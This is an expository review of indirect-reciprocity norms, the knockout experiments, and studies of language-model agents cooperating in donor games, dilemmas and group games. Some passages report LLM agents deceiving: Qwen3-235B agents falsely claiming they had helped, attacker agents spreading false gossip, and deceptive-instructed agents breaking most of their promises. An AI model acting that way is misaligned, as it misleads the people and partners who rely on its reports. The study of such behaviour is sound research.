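| Image scoring | GGBB | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | GGBG | Good | Good | Bad | Good |

Agents help those they consider good and refuse everyone else. An agent that considers everyone bad (BBBB) is therefore ALLD, and one that considers everyone good (GGGG) is ALLC.

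The four norms in the table differ only in how they treat dealings with bad recipients. Shunning and image scoring are strict in the sense used so far, because a donor loses its good reputation after every refusal. Simple standing is more forgiving, since a donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. Stern judging also allows those refusals, but a donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation.

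Image scoring is the only one of the four norms that ignores the recipient's reputation. According to *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, this makes it unstable on its own because errors and outright defectors can undermine it.

### The knockout experiments

*A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) studies social norms the way geneticists often study genes, by disabling one and seeing what goes wrong. The same four researchers extended the experiment in 2022 to find out whether a norm is needed only to establish cooperation or also to maintain it.

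The 2022 simulation starts with 400 agents whose norms are chosen at random. In each generation, every agent is a donor 400 times, with b = 5 and c = 1. An agent does the opposite of what it intended once in a thousand times, and an observer records the wrong verdict equally often. Each agent keeps its own opinion of every other agent, so two observers can disagree about the same donor.

After each generation, every agent gets a new norm that combines the codes of two parents letter by letter. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be parents. Each letter of the new code then has a 1% chance of flipping.

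The researchers removed a norm by giving any agent that would have adopted it one of the other 15 norms at random. They did this either from the first generation or from generation 1,000, by which time cooperation was stable in every run. The table shows the share of encounters in which the donor helped, averaged over 50 runs, at generation 1,000 for early removals and generation 2,000 for late ones.

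| Norm removed | Removed from the start | Removed after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.950 |
| Shunning | 0.041 | 0.952 |
| Image scoring | 0.039 | 0.924 |
| Simple standing | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Stern judging | 0.951 | 0.949 |
| ALLC | 0.635 | 0.880 |

The researchers borrowed two terms from ecology. Pioneer species are the first to settle on bare ground, such as fresh lava, and prepare it for others. Keystone species hold an ecosystem together even when they are not numerous, as sea otters do in kelp forests. Shunning, image scoring and simple standing are pioneer norms, because cooperation never develops if any one of them is missing. Only simple standing is also a keystone norm, because removing it makes established cooperation collapse.

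### Why defectors win without shunning

Forgiving norms struggle among defectors because their followers keep helping some of them. Suppose a few newcomers who follow simple standing enter a population of ALLD, and let g be the share of defectors they consider good. Defectors refuse everyone, and the newcomers consider a defector bad if it refused a good recipient and good if it refused a bad one. So g = 1 − g, which gives g = 1/2. The newcomers therefore help half the defectors they meet, as GTFT would with q = 1/2. The same is true of stern judging. Under shunning and image scoring, every refusal is bad, so newcomers with these norms soon help no defectors.

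Simple standing can still displace defectors if it is common enough. As it spreads, more recipients are good, and defectors have fewer chances to look good by refusing bad ones. If simple standing has a share x of the population, nobody makes mistakes and its followers agree about everyone, g falls to (1 − x)/(2 − x). The two strategies then earn the same when

x(b − c) − (1 − x)gc = xgb,

which gives an invasion barrier of x = c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 20% of the population. Each of the 16 norms starts with only about 6%.

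Shunning can invade a population of unconditional defectors (ALLD) because its followers lose almost nothing to defectors and sometimes help one another, which gives them a small advantage. In the simulations without shunning, defection dominated from the beginning, and no other norm could invade ALLD.

Shunning also needs image scoring. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed image scoring, shunning remained rare and could not overcome ALLD. They do not derive the reason, but a likely one is that image scorers refuse to help defectors, as shunners do, yet give credit for any help, even to a recipient with a bad reputation. Some agents therefore keep good reputations that they would lose if everyone followed shunning, which leaves more agents worth helping.

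### Why shunning cannot sustain cooperation

When simple standing is missing from the start, shunning still overcomes ALLD, but hardly anyone cooperates afterwards. Under shunning, an agent that meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets one too, whether it helps or refuses, so bad reputations spread.

This happens even if everyone follows shunning and all agents share the same opinions. Let h be the share of agents with a good reputation. A donor comes out of an encounter with a good reputation only if the recipient was good and it helped, or if the observers made a mistake. If both kinds of error have the same small probability e, h settles where

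h = h(1 − 3e) + e,

so only a third of the agents end up with a good reputation. Making errors rarer doesn't change this. It slows the loss of good reputations, but it also slows their recovery.

The problem is worse when opinions are private. If one agent wrongly considers a partner bad, it will think badly of everyone who helps that partner, and everyone else will think badly of it when it refuses to help.

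Under simple standing, an agent with a bad reputation regains a good one the next time it helps anyone or refuses a recipient with a bad reputation. In the meantime, others can help or refuse it without harming their own reputations.

By generation 1,000, most agents follow simple standing, image scoring, ALLC or GGGB. All four norms approve of helping anyone, and GGGB also approves of refusing good recipients but not bad ones. If simple standing disappears, none of the other three can protect cooperation. ALLC helps defectors, GGGB approves of a defector that refuses a good agent, and image scorers lose their good reputations by refusing bad agents.

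The knockout method introduces random norms, but these alone can't explain why removing simple standing is so damaging. Mixing the codes of image scoring and ALLC produces simple standing a quarter of the time, and the simulation gives each of these agents a random norm instead, which may be ALLD. Removing GGGB causes about as much disruption, yet cooperation remained at 0.935.

### How stern judging lost its importance

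In the 2017 model without errors, removing stern judging from the start reduced cooperation from 0.939 to 0.120, but removing it made no difference in the 2022 model.

Without errors, the population usually moves from shunning to simple standing by way of stern judging. Once shunning has eliminated ALLD, most agents still have bad reputations. Stern judging lets them regain good ones by refusing to help others with bad reputations. They then start helping each other, and cooperation rises abruptly. In 31 of 50 runs, the most common norm changed from shunning to stern judging, then to simple standing and finally to ALLC.

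Errors make stern judging less useful because its followers cannot settle a disagreement. If two observers disagree about whether a recipient is good, they will also disagree about the donor, no matter whether the donor helps or refuses. Under simple standing, they would at least agree that a donor who helps is good.

Yamamoto and colleagues also ran the 2017 model with the error rates later used in 2022. With errors, stern judging was the most common norm at some point during the rise of cooperation in 8 of 50 runs, compared with 38 without errors. More runs instead had a period when image scoring was the most common norm. Simple standing became more important. Removing it reduced cooperation to 0.055 with errors and to 0.412 without them.

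Errors are only part of the explanation. Removing stern judging from the 2017 model with errors still reduced cooperation from 0.980 to 0.616, and results varied widely between runs. The 2022 model has the same error rates but fewer agents, and observers update their opinions after each encounter instead of after a full round. Neither study shows which of these differences made stern judging unnecessary.

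### Did the strict norms have to come first?

Strict norms became common first. In all 50 runs of the 2017 model with errors, shunning was the most common norm shortly before cooperation rose sharply. By the end, only 0.2% of agents followed it.

The knockouts are also better evidence about timing than the simulations of TFT and GTFT, because the researchers removed the same norm at two different times. Removing shunning is disastrous at the start but harmless 1,000 generations later, so the population needs it only to reach cooperation. It would need shunning again if defectors took over, so the researchers recommend preserving a variety of norms.

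But the population also needs a forgiving norm, since cooperation failed without simple standing just as it failed without shunning. The forgiving norms didn't have to be introduced later, because cooperation still reached 0.952 in the standard runs, where all 16 norms were available from the beginning.

The experiments don't show whether simple standing could arrive late, because the researchers varied when a norm was removed but never when it was introduced. Removing simple standing "from the start" meant banning it for the whole run, so the failure could have come entirely from its absence after shunning had displaced ALLD. To settle this, the researchers would have to ban simple standing for the first few hundred generations and then allow it.

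The starting mix of norms mattered little. Yamamoto and colleagues report that populations that began with only ALLD (always defect) took similar paths to cooperation, because mutation introduced the missing norms.

### A norm that can replace the pioneer

A more sophisticated norm may both displace defectors and forgive. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) reports a supercomputer study of norms that also depend on the donor's own previous reputation. Combining these norms with different rules for whom to help gives 2,080 distinct strategies.

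The most successful norm, called L1, works like simple standing except when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Simple standing makes the donor good again, but under L1 it stays bad until it helps someone, so a defector that has lost its reputation cannot recover it by refusing other defectors. In the earlier calculation, g falls to zero instead of one half, and L1 can invade ALLD without help from shunning.

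Even so, cooperation stayed below 20% in a single population of 50 agents when all 2,080 strategies could appear and 1% of judgements were wrong. After L1 became established, ALLC spread by chance and ALLD followed, as in the cycle from TFT to ALLC to ALLD.

Cooperation was much more common when Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups whose members dealt only with each other and occasionally copied strategies from other groups. ALLD often dominated at first, but more and more groups switched to L1, and cooperation became almost complete under a wide range of conditions. A few groups of defectors survived, which kept ALLC from spreading everywhere.

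When Murase and Hilbe allowed only strategies that ignore the donor's previous reputation, cooperation did not develop at all in the single population. This seems to contradict the knockout experiments, in which such norms produced cooperation. The mutation rate is a likely reason. Mutations in their model are so rare that usually only one strategy is present, whereas shunning needed image scoring alongside it to overcome ALLD. Shunning's role as a pioneer may therefore depend on a steady supply of different norms.

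### How language models judge people who help the wrong person

If people or AI agents ask a language model whom to trust, the model's judgements could become the norm for a whole market. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to label the donor good or bad.

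Nearly all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but they differed on refusing to help one. Earlier and smaller models tended towards image scoring, which counts that refusal as bad, while newer and larger ones tended towards simple standing, which does not. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B combined image scoring with shunning.

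Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopt the same norm and can choose between ALLC, ALLD and helping only those with a good reputation. With shared opinions, b/c = 5 and errors in 1% of actions and judgements, the norms produced these average levels of cooperation.

| Norm | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.24 |

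Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which corresponds to cooperation of about 0.5 to 0.75. But small deviations could have a large effect. GPT-4o judged bad recipients almost as simple standing prescribes, yet it led to little cooperation because it sometimes approved of refusing a good person.

The ranking changes when opinions are private. Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation with shared opinions and almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases. Stern judging could therefore help a market with one central reputation register, but it would leave almost no cooperation if each agent kept its own records.

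Everyone in this simulation follows the same norm, so it can't show which norm would win against others. But it suggests that shunning, the norm that eliminated defectors in the knockout experiments, is rare among language models. The 21 models are also no longer the newest, and even versions from the same family differed sharply.

Two instructions that both aim at cooperation can push models in opposite directions on whether to excuse defection. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved towards image scoring, which condemns defection even against bad players. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), which studies games with several players, instead asked models for norms that sustain cooperation while resisting free riders, and mentioned that defection can be acceptable. The models then became more willing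 to approve of defecting against bad players.

Even with this advice, the models usually disapproved when a good player defected in a group with exactly one bad member. A defector could therefore keep benefiting from the group, and ALLD could in theory invade.

### Gossip and hostile newcomers

Agents also have to act on reputations. *SODE* (2026) found that publicly recording actions raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by about 4 points among models trained only to follow instructions.

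*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build reputations without a central register. In its system, ALIGN, the recipient publishes a short message about the donor after each encounter, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism. Nine agents play 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff.

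Gossip can make cooperation worthwhile if agents care enough about the future. Suppose a donor who refuses never receives help again, and agents alternate between giving and receiving. If a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as one now, a cooperator can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

while a defector gets nothing more. Cooperation pays if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. But if everyone ignores the gossip and defects, no single agent gains by cooperating, so theory alone cannot predict which outcome the agents will reach.

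In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and the agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors helped. In the two columns with signals, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Signals with no agreed meaning | Signals with an agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
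| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |

Every model cooperated more with written gossip than without it, and this did not require a group of strict agents to come first. Cooperation by o4-mini fell sharply when the signals had no agreed meaning, which shows how much can depend on agents understanding reports the same way. Language models probably get much of this shared understanding from their training, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

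In one test of hostile newcomers, an agent that always defected and never posted a message joined the population. The other agents helped it less often the more they encountered it, and most of their messages about it were negative. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

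These tests are milder than the knockout experiments, where defectors controlled the population before shunning displaced them. ALIGN faced at most two hostile agents, and the agents did not copy successful strategies, so defection could not spread by imitation.

Because the lone defector stayed silent, the simulation also avoided a problem with one-sided reports. In ALIGN, only the recipient reports on the donor. If an agent refuses to help a known defector, the defector writes the report, and readers may mistake the justified refusal for defection. Letting donors report on themselves does not reliably solve this. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner remained fully honest and cooperative, but agents using Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether and often claimed that they had helped. A platform could instead automatically attach the recipient's past record to each report,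 so that readers can see whether a refusal was justified.

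## Strategies written by language models, from equal and hostile starting mixes

In the simulations so far, researchers chose the strategies or a computer drew them at random. In a market of AI agents, language models would write many of the strategies, which might not resemble the ones that theorists study. Several groups have therefore asked models to write strategies and had those strategies compete.

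### How one attitude takes over

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. They collected 25 strategies for each of three requested attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). The models described each strategy in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned the descriptions into code, which the researchers checked before running it.

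The strategies came from three prompts. The Default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy. Refine then has the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. Prose describes a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory, and the model then adapts its plan to the game.

A Moran process then determines which attitude takes over a population of 12 agents. Each agent has an attitude and, for each match, randomly draws one of the 25 strategies with that attitude. Before each replacement, every agent plays every other agent for 1,000 rounds. There is no mutation, so an attitude that dies out can't return, and the process ends when only one is left.

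If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is 33% if it starts with four agents and 67% if it starts with eight. Selection works against an attitude that takes over less often than this.

ChatGPT-4o's strategies show how much the starting mix can matter. Each column of the table gives one attitude's average points per round against each opponent under the Default prompt.

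| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, all three attitudes average 1.94 points a round, so the population starts very close to the invasion barrier. Aggressive agents took over in 66% of the 100 runs, about as often as expected by chance. When the three attitudes started in equal shares, cooperative and neutral agents scored well above aggressive ones, and aggressive agents took over in only 14% of runs.

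### The same test with later models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), with 500 runs per condition. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The next table shows how often aggressive agents took over under the Default prompt, with the 2025 results in the last two rows.

| Model | Equal shares | Equal shares, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
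|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |

In the remaining runs, cooperative or neutral agents took over. Agents with these two attitudes are hard to tell apart because both usually cooperate first and then reciprocate.

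*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) applied the same test to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Both studies have 12 cases, one for each combination of model and prompt. The table shows the average rate of aggressive takeover over those cases, with the range in brackets.

| Starting mix | Chance alone | Claude, Gemini and GPT models | Chinese models |
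|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 13% (2–27%) | 13% (1–23%) |
| Equal shares, noise | 33% | 29% (14–40%) | 35% (25–44%) |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 42% (12–65%) | 42% (17–70%) |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 65% (52–77%) | 68% (55–80%) |

Without noise, selection works against aggression from both starting mixes. An aggressive majority still wins much more often than an aggressive minority, partly because eight agents have twice as many chances as four to become the ancestor of the whole population.

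With noise and an aggressive majority, the averages are almost exactly what chance would produce. Selection does little to change the starting shares, so the first agents matter most in this condition.

### Why noise leaves so much to chance

The aggressive strategies that Qwen3-Max wrote under the Default prompt never cooperated in the games without noise, so they were ALLD in practice. The model's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round against each other and 0.999 against the aggressive ones, as TFT would against ALLD over 1,000 rounds. The cooperative strategies' invasion barrier is below 0.1%.

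Even so, the aggressive agents took over in 19% of runs when they started with a majority. The takeover formula for the Moran process, extended to a start with four reciprocators, gives 20%. The reciprocators earn about one and a half times as much as the defectors at the start, but the population is so small that the four can easily die out by bad luck. With 120 agents in the same proportions, the defectors would win less than once in 10,000 runs.

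Noise shrinks the reciprocators' lead. When two TFT players meet, mistakes lower their scores from 3 points a round to 2.25, as in the 1992 simulation. With 10% of moves flipped, ALLD scores 1.6 points against TFT instead of about 1, because TFT cooperates more often, both by accident and in response to ALLD's accidental cooperation. In the hostile mix, TFT then scores only 6% more than ALLD, and ALLD's chance of taking over rises from 20% to 54%.

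Most of the language models' strategies did worse than this in the noisy hostile mix. The models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so neither side was necessarily playing TFT or ALLD. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also hides aggression, since an agent can't tell whether a defection was deliberate and may hesitate to retaliate.

The result can't be assumed to hold in large markets, because a 6% payoff advantage has little effect among 12 agents but a much larger one in a bigger population. With 120 agents, a third of them TFT players, the same formula gives ALLD less than a 10% chance of taking over, even with the noise. A larger population wouldn't help the reciprocators where noise leaves them with no advantage.

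### What the labels hide

An aggressive takeover does not always end in mutual defection. Under the Default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1 point a round against each other, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After the model criticised and rewrote them, they earned 2.43. The rewritten strategies took over in 59% of runs that started from an aggressive majority without noise, compared with 12% for the originals. But a population made up entirely of the rewritten strategies would still earn about four fifths of the payoff from full cooperation.

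Aggressive strategies that cooperate with each other are also harder to displace than ALLD. Under the Prose prompt, GLM-5.1's aggressive strategies earned 1.54 points from each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.17 from the aggressive ones. Cooperative newcomers therefore start at a disadvantage, and the calculated invasion barrier, the share of the population they need to overcome it, is about 29%. The aggressive agents won 70% of the runs in which they started with a majority.

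The word "cooperative" can also mislead. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated in only 2.6% of rounds against its aggressive ones, and Qwen3-Max's did so in only 0.1%. Both sets let hardly any defections pass, so they were strict in the sense used for TFT and GTFT. These experiments therefore mostly compare reciprocators with aggressors, and they can't show whether strict reciprocators must spread before forgiving ones can. Testing that would require sorting the strategies by how they respond to a defection, rather than by the prompt used to generate them.

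The experiments also vary only the starting mix. All three attitudes are present from the start, and no strategies enter later. If an aggressive majority wins, the runs don't show whether a later group of reciprocators could have displaced it. The payoffs suggest that even two late reciprocators would have had an advantage in Qwen3-Max's case without noise, but that in GLM-5.1's case they would have needed to make up close to a third of the population.

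### Differences between providers

In the first replication, outcomes differed more between companies than between model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its predecessor produced nearly the same results when strategies started in equal shares without noise. Under the Prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates of aggressive takeover, at 65% from an aggressive majority and 77% when noise was added, compared with 46% and 66% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

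A difference between providers might come from the companies' training, but it might also come from the translation, because each provider's own model translated the strategies into code. The two Gemini models also differed considerably from each other.

In the study of Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar removed the translation problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for all four models, and clear differences between them remained. With equal starting shares, no noise and the Default prompt, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs with Qwen3-Max, 2% with Kimi K2.5, 8% with GLM-5.1 and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models, so a model's laboratory is more informative to a buyer than its country.

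As a check, DeepSeek V4 translated a tenth of the strategies again. The rates of aggressive takeover under the Default prompt changed by at most four percentage points. But in five of the 12 cases, the most common winner switched between cooperative and neutral, which confirms that those two labels mean little here.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 paper, also finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models.

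### Models that choose every move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) asked models for a decision in every round rather than a written strategy fixed before the match. Their populations had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. After each of five phases, strategies that scored above average gained agents and the others lost them.

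Match length had the largest effect. In the tournament with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mix did not change when each round had a 25% chance of being the last. At 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from two agents to three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two.

When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew to 16 agents. The other eight agents played suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was gone by the third phase. It could not have survived under any order of arrival. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat can resist constant defection only if the probability of another round is at least one half, and here that probability was one quarter.

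The tournaments also show how forgiving the models were. In a final contest, three language models played against each other, a random player and a program that tried to identify its opponent's strategy. The table's first two columns show how often each model cooperated after two kinds of round. The last column shows how often it would cooperate with ALLD, calculated by assuming it kept to those rates.

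| Model | After being exploited | After mutual defection | Implied rate against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 14% |

With these payoffs, the limit on forgiveness found earlier is one half. Claude 3 Haiku was about at that limit, and the other two models were safely below it, though a model might well become stricter when facing an opponent that never cooperates. Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness did no harm in this contest. Each type started with four agents, and Claude 3 Haiku finished with five, Gemini 2.5 Flash with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

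Newer models have since replaced these small ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros always started from equal numbers and ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two agents could easily be luck. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a larger field of 240 classic strategies and found that language models matched the best of them. The models tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked and were generous afterwards, which again suggests that many models reciprocate without special instructions.

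### When agents can explain themselves

None of the agents in these experiments could talk to each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) let agents exchange messages between rounds and compared the results with silent games. Every agent ran on the model Gemma-3-12B and was told to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Each pair played 30 rounds, and 10% of moves were flipped.

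Messages made the neutral agents more forgiving. Without messages, they retaliated harshly and returned to cooperation after only 9% of mutual defections. With messages, this rose to 22%, because a partner could explain that a defection had been a mistake or announce that it would cooperate next. The deceptive agents also promised to cooperate, but broke 84% of those promises.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs. Because the averages came from a limited number of games, the team repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data. Without messages, a fully neutral population was stable in 86% of the versions and a fully deceptive one in 26%. These figures add up to 112%, so both populations were stable in at least 12% of the versions, and there the starting mix would decide which one emerged. With messages, the deceptive agents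 died out, and a fully benevolent population was stable in 70% of the versions.

Communication therefore made the starting mix less important in games between two agents, but more important in a four-player game where agents chose between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning up so that apples would keep growing for everyone. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 points a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while its partners' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4. A single benevolent agent among three deceptive ones did worse than the others, with or without messages.

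An agent with a single partner can stop cooperating if that partner lies, but in the apple game an agent that stops cleaning harms everyone, so a liar can keep benefiting as long as the others clean.

### Why larger groups became selfish

The same difficulty helps explain why Willis and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic result in their 2026 simulation of 512 users of AI assistants. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote their own selfish and collective strategies in advance. The assistants played in groups of four or 64.

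The three games each lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, a stock regrows if agents limit what they take. The table shows the share of users with collective instructions after 2,000 generations. It also shows total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

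| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominated in all three games, and earnings collapsed. GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions was the most common choice in the public goods game (65% of users) and the collective-risk game (80%), though the same model's cooperative strategies did best in the two-player experiments.

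Differences between the games explain much of the contrast. An agent in these groups sees how many others cooperated but not which ones, so it can't retaliate only against defectors, as TFT does. An agent also loses more by cooperating in a large group. If it contributes 1 point to the public good, it gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Small groups also help collective users because chance sometimes puts four of them together, and they then earn so much that others copy them. This has a similar effect to assortment. In a group of 64, the mix is nearly always close to that of the whole population, so collective users rarely get this advantage.

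Both populations had the same number of agents, so the result doesn't mean that cooperation must fail in a market with hundreds of agents. The two-player experiments are the better guide if agents trade in pairs and remember their partners, while the group games are better if agents anonymously share a resource, such as a service that slows down when too many of them use it.

The long-run figures are also weak evidence about order, because mutation kept reintroducing every combination of model and instruction, and the starting mix had 2,000 generations in which to fade. Willis and colleagues also ran a more useful test without copying, in which they fixed the share of collective strategies and measured the group's earnings. In the public goods game, earnings dropped sharply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when the collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies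 kept earnings high even when all of them were selfish, because they were more willing to cooperate. Since the results differ so much between models, a designer who wants to know how many cooperative agents a new market needs would have to run this test on the actual models.

### Whom an agent is compared with

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone lost their remaining units with a fixed probability. An equal split of the 120 units is 20 per player.

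The models mostly acted out of habit. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. With scripted partners, none of the five consistently chose the highest-paying response. A model that cooperates with copies of itself may therefore be following a default, and might not protect itself if the first agents in a market were hostile.

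Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if users copied higher earners. Within a group, a player who contributes less than another always keeps more, whether or not the group reaches its target. In a population of only six agents, all in the same group, selection therefore favoured the model that contributed least, and the group missed its target more often as that model spread.

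With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection instead favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when risk was moderate or high. Low contributors still beat the others in their own group, but they were more often in groups that missed the target, which lowered their average across the population.

A larger population helped cooperation here, whereas larger groups hurt it in the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues. Group size stayed at six here, and only the range of agents that users could compare and copy grew. A platform that ranks agents against their direct partners would therefore reward those that contribute least, even when groups without them do better. Ranking agents by their average earnings across many groups would also count the losses from failed groups.

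## Agents that learn from their own play or from earlier generations

When language models wrote their strategies as code, the strategies were fixed once the matches began. With deployed agents, a developer can show a new agent what worked for previous ones, and an agent can adjust its behaviour to its own results. A population might then move from strictness to forgiveness without any new strategy entering from outside.

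### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied agents that learn from their predecessors. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. The donor in each pair decides how many of its units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles every round. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can benefit from giving only through its reputation. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

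After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, then adapt it into their own strategies. This continues for ten generations. The table shows the results of five runs per model, and five more in which a donor could also spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, where allowed | Resources when punishment was allowed |
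|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three runs, failed in two | +4.35% | 0.06% | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | +1.23% | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

In the runs without punishment, Vallinder and Hughes plot average wealth in the thousands of units for Claude's best societies, while GPT-4o's stayed below 40. Compounding makes the differences in wealth much larger than the differences in giving. If every donor gave 44% each time, the agents would finish with about 240 units on average, compared with about 550 at 54% and about 5,400 at 80%.

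The punishment result is weak evidence on whether sanctions help. Claude's punishment rate of 0.06% amounts to about four punishments across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have made agents more generous, or the improvement may be due to chance. Gemini's agents punished in one of every seven encounters and became poorer.

### Did the first generation decide the rest?

Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society is bound to end up defecting if its first generation donates too little. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded.

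This fits the idea that the starting mix matters, but five runs are very few. Even if first-generation donations had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest first-generation donations one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes ran Claude ten more times with the same settings, but they show only how the agents' resources changed over time and don't use these runs to test the threshold.

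Initial generosity also can't explain much of the difference between models, because Gemini's best run began almost as generously as Claude's. Selection may explain some of it. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run.

A third explanation is that Claude tends to make advice more generous when it rewrites it, and GPT-4o does this less. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from. If this explanation is right, donations could rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule this explanation out.

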